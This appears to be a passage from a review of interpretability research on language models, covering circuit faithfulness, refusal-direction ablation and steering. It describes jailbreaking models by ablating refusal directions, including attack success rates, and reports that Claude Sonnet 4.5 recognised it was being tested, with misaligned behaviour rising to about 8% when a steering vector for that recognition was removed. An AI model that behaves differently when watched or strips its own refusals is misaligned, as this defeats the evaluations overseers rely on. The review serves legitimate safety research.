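Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found circuits for several tasks in GPT-2 Small and tested each circuit on the other tasks. One task was to name a category, as in completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", and another was to name a country from its capital. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. The two circuits shared 58% of their combined components. This overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted the asymmetry.

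Hanna and colleagues suggest that the category circuit did better because it was much larger. It was also moderately faithful on tasks about grammar and gender stereotypes, which have little to do with categories. A large circuit can score well on a new task because it contains the parts that task needs, even if most of the circuit does something else. The category circuit's score of 0.61 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than success in both directions would be.

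Some circuits did transfer between tasks in both directions. Hanna and colleagues tested three versions of a task in which the model must continue with a larger number, using war dates, prices and bare sequences. Each version's circuit was highly faithful on the other two. The circuits for naming a country from its capital and a capital from its country were also highly faithful on each other's tasks.

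### The same task in different words

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026), Rai, Geva and Yao made smaller changes, keeping each task the same but varying its wording, difficulty or the kind of names it used. They then found a separate circuit for each version in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit from one version did worse on a second version than the second version's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

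| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

For indirect objects, replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X" prevented circuits from transferring in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. A person would probably say the two versions pose the same problem, and GPT-2 solves both almost perfectly, so its accuracy does not reveal the difference between their circuits.

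The failures varied widely in size. In the two addition pairs that transferred only one way, no circuit lost more than about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, while the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93. Addition and sequence completion show that a change of wording does not always matter. In Llama, a circuit that Rai and colleagues found using sums in digits, such as "10 + 50 =", was fully faithful on sums written in words.

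Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs with no transfer the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. The mechanisms probably differ only partly, since circuits in these pairs shared 30% to 48% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits from two halves of the same prompts. Because even those halves shared only 58%, the search for a circuit is noisy even when the task stays the same.

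### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit can also score well on the original prompts while combining two mechanisms, and the score alone won't reveal this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

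The same could happen with a refusal benchmark that pools requests about fraud, weapons and hate speech. If Llama used different mechanisms to refuse them, a single circuit could be faithful to the whole benchmark and still misdescribe how the model handles any one topic.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter most on each one before searching for circuits. This could help with choosing features for transport, because the groups come from the model's internal behaviour instead of a researcher's guess about topics or framings. For the seven pairs with no transfer, the method largely separated the two versions without being given labels for which prompt came from which version. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also specialised clearly in one version or the other. For the remaining 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than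 splitting the prompts at random, so it detects large differences in mechanism more reliably than small ones.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

All of these comparisons assume that a higher faithfulness score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same automated method had found for the same task. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's, using KL divergence. They then checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the full model's own answer.

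On four tasks in pretrained models, including one on indirect objects, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Most of these mistakes had little effect, and choosing the wrong circuit lowered accuracy by an average of about 1 to 2 percentage points. Some disagreement between faithfulness and accuracy is also inevitable, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still rank the wrong answer first when two answers are nearly tied.

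The errors became much more serious when Geng and colleagues replaced the missing signals with zeros instead of signals from other prompts. In one experiment, they made controlled changes to a known circuit for the larger-number task and compared the resulting versions. With signals from other prompts, faithfulness was higher for the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 1.2 points. With zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. The circuits and their ranking on new prompts were the same in both cases. Directional ablation also sets a component to zero, so this is another reason to repeat an ablation with the component set to its normal value on harmless prompts.

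Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Removing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining parts unusual inputs, which affect some circuits more than others. They tested this by restoring some of the missing signals to their normal values in 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and the same restoration worked on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a search that long might also reverse some correct rankings. The result is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but it doesn't show that distortion causes 96% of such errors.

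The check on new prompts also replaces the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so it doesn't test the circuit in its normal surroundings. And it measures whether the circuit reaches the right answers, which the circuit could do by a route that the full model doesn't use.

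## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Circuits and refusal directions fail in similar ways. An intervention has a large effect under one set of conditions, but when the conditions change, the effect shrinks, disappears or turns out to have another explanation. The last column of the table uses the five claims defined earlier, from the benchmark claim up to the general-mechanism claim.

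| Study | What the researchers changed | Prompts in the main test | Claim | What then varied | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | One direction, in every layer of 13 chat models | Direct harmful requests in English | One direction mediates refusal | System prompt, language, reason for refusing | Benchmark; control over direct requests; some support for mediator |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Directions found by gradient descent | Direct harmful requests in English | Several mechanisms drive refusal | Source of the vector and its route to the output, in work by Cheng and colleagues | Benchmark and control |
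| Zhao and colleagues | A harm direction and a refusal direction | Questions about whether a request could cause harm | Models encode harm and refusal separately | Model, random controls | Benchmark; part of the concept claim |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Moral content in OLMo-3's activations | 42 matched pairs of requests | Refusal depends on harm, not on wider moral content | Model | Benchmark; some support for mediator in OLMo-3 |
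| Epifantsev and colleagues | Attention heads that favour answer letters | Multiple-choice WMDP questions | Choosing a letter suppresses refusal | Model | Benchmark, in Llama only |
| Khindkar and Povarova | 250 features in Gemma 2 9B | Harmful requests and questions about the model | Two kinds of refusal use separate circuits | Scorer, layer | Benchmark, with a smaller effect under a better scorer |
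| Rimsky and colleagues | A steering vector in Llama-2 7B | Two-option questions | Steering carries over to open-ended text | Answer format | Benchmark, for refusal |
| *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* | One direction, in every layer of four reasoning models | Harmful and borderline requests | Ablation increases harmful compliance | Edit, direction and scorer, in GPT-OSS-20B | Benchmark; control disputed in GPT-OSS-20B |
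| Wang and colleagues, on languages | A refusal direction from English prompts | Translated harmful requests | The direction is universal across languages | Languages with little training data | Benchmark; control in widely used languages |
| Kim and Han | A direction built from four other models, added to Mistral 7B | JailbreakBench and XSTest | Directions carry over between model families | Strength, random controls | Benchmark; limited control in one model |
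| Meng and colleagues | The weights of one MLP in GPT-J | Factual statements | Fairly early MLPs recall facts | Layer edited | Benchmark and control |
| Makelov and colleagues | One direction inside an MLP of GPT-2 Small | Sentences with two names | A patch can work through a dormant pathway | Patching the whole MLP | Only a benchmark claim for the patch |
| Rai and colleagues | Every signal outside a circuit | One version of a task | The circuit performs the task | Wording, difficulty, kinds of name | Benchmark; generality in 43 of 136 pairs |

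All the benchmark claims still stand, although few of the results have been rerun exactly. Most control claims have held up, but over a narrower range than their titles suggest. No claim about a general mechanism of refusal has held up when the model or the reason for refusing changed. This pattern is partly a matter of logic, since a stronger claim can be refuted in more ways. The best-supported mediator in any of these studies is the position signal in GPT-2's residual stream, which the researchers could compare with a circuit that had already been established separately.

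### Why results failed to carry over

Reweighting can repair a failure that comes only from a different mix of prompts. Ivanova's ablations in Qwen2.5 14B show how large such a failure could be. Ablating the English direction raised compliance by 94.9 percentage points on English requests but by only 7.1 points on Tajik ones, mostly because the model already answered nearly all of the Tajik requests. A benchmark with 90% English and 10% Tajik requests would therefore show an effect of

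$$0.9 \times 94.9 + 0.1 \times 7.1 = 86.1 \text{ points}$$

and one with the opposite mix would show 15.9 points. None of the disagreements in the table seems to have so simple a cause, so reweighting alone would not have settled any of them.

Reweighting a benchmark's prompts cannot make up for a kind of prompt that the benchmark lacks. For example, the original ablation experiments included no requests that a model refuses because it cannot answer them, so only new prompts could show that many of these refusals survive ablation.

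Changing the template has the same consequence even when the requests stay the same, as the Llama-2 results with and without the system prompt showed. Once researchers have both results, they can use reweighting again. If 30% of the people using the ablated Llama-2 7B kept the system prompt, and everyone sent requests like those in HarmBench, the expected compliance rate would be $0.3 \times 22.6 + 0.7 \times 79.9$, or 62.7%. The multiple-choice version of WMDP is a harder case because there are almost no refusals to measure until researchers change the format.

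A scorer problem is usually the easiest to fix, because researchers can rescore saved outputs without rerunning the model. Khindkar and Povarova found that after ablation, Gemma often switched to third-person warnings such as "This is a dangerous request" or discussed the legality and risks of a request. Phrase matching can fail to count these answers as refusals, even though they withhold the harmful help. Researchers can't rescore the outputs if they saved only the probability of the first token or cut the outputs off too early to show whether the model went on to comply.

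Extending a claim to a new model requires repeating the intervention on that model and choosing a suitable layer to measure. Reblitz-Richardson found that patching harmful content into Llama at layer 16 raised its refusal signal, but patching it out barely lowered the signal. Llama's refusals therefore looked much harder to reverse than OLMo-3's. An index of this asymmetry was +0.82 for Llama at layer 16. At layer 12, it was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo-3, though the Llama figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Llama's refusal was probably already determined before layer 16, so most of the apparent difference between the models came from measuring Llama too late. Llama's refusals also differed in depending on broader moral content, and that difference was still present at layer 12.

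An intervention can also fail because it pushes activations outside their normal range. Testing more prompts does not help, since the edit may do the same damage on every prompt. The remedy is to repeat the experiment on the same prompts with activation values that the model produces in ordinary runs. Using such values made a large difference in Geng and colleagues' circuit comparisons.

### Tests that separated rival explanations

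Some of the most informative experiments filled in a missing combination of conditions, as Zhao and colleagues did by testing harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. The multiple-choice research still lacks one such combination. Epifantsev and colleagues changed the instructions one part at a time but kept the four answer options in the prompt throughout, so they did not test an instruction to answer in one word on a question without options. If Llama stopped refusing in that condition too, the demand for a very short answer would be enough to suppress refusal, and competition from the answer letters could not be the whole explanation.

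The choice of random control has changed conclusions both for and against an effect. A stricter comparison with random vectors removed the apparent effect of the harm direction on Llama-3.1 8B's replies. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) translated a refusal direction from one model's activation space into another's and ablated it there, including between Mistral and Mamba, a model that does not use attention. In the transfer from Mamba to Mistral, a random direction translated in the same way had enough effect that the refusal direction did not stand out. When the control was a perpendicular random direction instead, the attack success rate was 60.0% for the refusal direction and 27.0% for the control.

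The translation step may have mixed some of the refusal direction into the first random direction, which would be a good reason to replace it. But a researcher who changes the control after an unwelcome result could also be searching for a favourable result, so it is better to choose the control in advance. A 27% success rate for a random direction is high enough that it needs to be compared with the unedited model's rate.

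A null result also needs a control. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether OLMo-3's refusal direction shared any content with its moral directions at the template token just before the answer, and checked the test by measuring how much known moral directions overlapped with one another. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, although matched random directions could score as high as 0.557. The test could not detect moral content at that position even when it was certainly there. A low score for the refusal direction would therefore not have shown that it shared no content with the moral directions, which is why the later patching experiments were necessary.

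Predictions made in advance limit how freely researchers can interpret a result. Reblitz-Richardson had published criteria for deciding what refusal depends on before obtaining the Qwen2.5 7B result. In that model, patching the moral directions reproduced 54% of the effect on the refusal signal, compared with 38% for harm alone and about 66% for moral judgement. Without fixed criteria, researchers could easily have described this as another case of refusal depending on broad moral content. Under the published criteria, the verdict was "indeterminate" because 19 pairs of requests were too few to decide.

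The same study makes a prediction that nobody has tested yet. In three of the models, refusals that depended on fewer dimensions of moral content seemed easier to reverse. Three points can fit many patterns, and the models differ in size, family and training. A fair test would be to train one version of a single base model to reason before answering, and to predict the change in reversibility before measuring it. A correct prediction about the new version would be far better evidence than another explanation of the original three.

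Checks on normal processing often exposed problems that larger samples would not have revealed. Makelov and colleagues ran one such check by patching a whole MLP activation in GPT-2. In OLMo-3, measurements from unmodified runs provided a likely reason why ablation had increased refusals.

### Why a similar benchmark adds little

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two explanations of a successful ablation. On the first, the model normally uses the direction to refuse. On the second, the ablation damages something else that refusal needs. Both predict that the ablation will work on another set of direct English requests. With made-up probabilities, say the first explanation gives success a 95% chance and the second gives it 90%. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between the explanations by the ratio of these probabilities:

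$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90}$$

Success on five such benchmarks would raise the probability of the first explanation from a prior of 50% to only about 57%, even if the benchmarks were independent. They usually aren't, because their compilers borrow prompts from the same collections.

Now suppose the researcher sets the component to the value it normally takes on harmless requests, instead of setting it to zero. If this edit has an 80% chance of stopping refusal under the first explanation and a 20% chance under the second, one success raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 80%. This experiment needs no new prompts, and it is more informative because the two explanations predict different results.

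Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference, and running a similar benchmark is like weighing the filings again on a second scale.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) defends LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, using a direction associated with successful jailbreaks. The researchers computed this direction separately from three datasets, and the choice of dataset changed attack success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the defence does not depend on one dataset. But all three directions came from the same model and the same kind of attack image, so a direction that responds to the style of those images might pass the test as easily as one that helps determine whether the model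 complies.

Similar benchmarks are still worth running for a control claim, because they make the estimated effect more precise and can reveal whether it depends on particular wording. But they do little to distinguish between mechanisms that predict the same results.

### Two audits of causal language

Two position papers from 2026 tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers. They classified both the method behind each claim and the claim's wording on the same scale of association, intervention and counterfactuals. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so authors were not just shortening their claims to save space.

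The figure depends heavily on how readers interpret ordinary scientific language. Joshi and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the main classification, with human oversight. The share fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting 12 claims that seemed too strong only because of conventional verbs or phrases such as "the circuit". When seven language models classified the claims with a fixed prompt, the shares ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63% covers variation between papers, but not this disagreement between classifiers.

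Joshi and colleagues classify even the word "encodes" inconsistently. Their audit instructions treat "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The audit also counted hedged wording such as "may encode" as the full claim. It therefore supports the modest conclusion that readers could easily take many of these claims too strongly. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the audit as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

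Lin and Liu checked 30 papers for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the evidence, and found none. However, their two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, publication details and type of method. An abstract would rarely mention such a section, so this result is almost no evidence about whether the full papers contained one.

Their closer reading of ten papers is better evidence on this point because it covered the main text. None of the ten had a dedicated section, but six discussed some of their assumptions. One person coded the papers, which were not a random sample, so the audit can show that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

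In the larger audit, the two coders agreed on how well papers disclosed their assumptions only 57% of the time. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that abstracts don't contain enough information to judge. Their recommendation doesn't depend on either count, because a reader who knows that a patching result assumes no dormant pathway can test that assumption whether or not most papers mention it.

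### The pragmatic objection

Some interpretability researchers doubt that establishing mechanisms should be the main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They recommend working instead on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen because solving them would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal that researchers usually cannot test directly.

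Their argument draws on their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 working on. They often judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but could not tell what a better score meant for understanding the model. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

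They also point to a case in which partial understanding was enough. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model could often recognise that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their account of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete, and the vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

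Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. They recommend asking, "What happens when I test on a different distribution?" rather than trusting one benchmark. They also allow claims about mechanism. They count a successful prediction about an intervention as a proxy task, and their example is the prediction that ablating a refusal direction will jailbreak a model.

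Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic approach depends on the kind of causal assumption it seems to avoid. They argue that success on a proxy is evidence about the larger goal only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite the failure of sparse autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data as an example, because the training data had not determined which features would carry over.

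Both sides therefore cite the same failure. Nanda and colleagues are right that a practical test exposed it, and Joshi and colleagues are right that the test result does not show which other classifiers will fail. But Joshi and colleagues also claim that causal theory makes such failures predictable, which is harder to accept when they list the prediction of transfer as an open research question. Researchers can use the theory to decide which assumption to check, but they have not yet shown that it regularly predicts the result.

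In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the intervention worked in practice, but its mechanism is still in question. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the steering vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, and so cause the behaviour it appeared to reveal. They think this is unlikely but worth checking. One could test it by applying the same vector in conversations that the model already treats as real. The rate of misaligned behaviour should hardly change there if the vector only stops the model from recognising tests, but should rise there too if the vector itself causes misalignment.

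Whether researchers need to know the mechanism depends on what they want to do. Someone who can test a method on the actual model, with the prompts and settings that will be used, may need only a control claim. Nanda and colleagues' larger goals mostly concern future models, which nobody can test yet. A success today is useful for those goals only if there is some reason to expect it to carry over to future models.

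### Models with little or no testing

The original ablation experiments included chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, but much of the later work on mechanism used models about a tenth of that size. Epifantsev and colleagues studied two 8-billion-parameter models and do not know whether larger models have counterparts to the layers they identified. The four models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The published evidence discussed above for GPT-OSS-120B comes only from steering.

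The transfer experiments with Mamba show that removing a refusal direction can work in a model without attention, and the LLaVA results extend related methods to images. But these experiments cover only a few small models, and neither set of results establishes how those models normally refuse.

The largest commercial models are a bigger gap in the evidence. Their weights are secret, so outside researchers cannot ablate a direction in them, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment was about test recognition, not refusal. Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are also largely untested. An agent might accept a request and refuse only many steps later, when it discovers what the task involves. A benchmark of single requests contains no such refusals, so reweighting its prompts or adding more of the same kind could not show whether a refusal direction affects these later refusals.
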